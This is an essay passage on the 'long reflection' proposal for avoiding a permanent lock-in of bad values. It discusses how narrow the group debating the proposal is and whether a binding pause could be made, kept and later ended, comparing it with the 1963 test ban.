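The danger here is that humanity will permanently commit itself to bad values. Philosophers noticed this danger early, probably well before anyone could settle another star system or build a regime that never changes. But no government has put a long reflection on its agenda, and AI may leave less time for one than supporters expected when they proposed it.

The proposal's whole purpose is open moral argument, so in theory it does better at this than anything else. But the argument has involved few people in practice, many of them connected with effective altruism. Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, admits that his online community awards status for spotting careless reasoning in others. Such people would naturally want humanity to spend centuries reasoning carefully. Cremer and Kemp's question about who "we" are applies here as much as to existential risk.

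Nobody has made a binding decision to postpone irreversible steps while humanity reflects. The proposal would need rules for both starting and ending the reflection, but its supporters have said much less about ending it.

We can only guess whether people would keep such a decision. The signatories of the 1963 test ban have kept it for 63 years, which is less than 1% of the time MacAskill suggested. A limited ban on interstellar probes might last, since few people would want to break it at first. The test of whether people kept a decision also needs to change here, because a reflection that they could never end would be a failure too.
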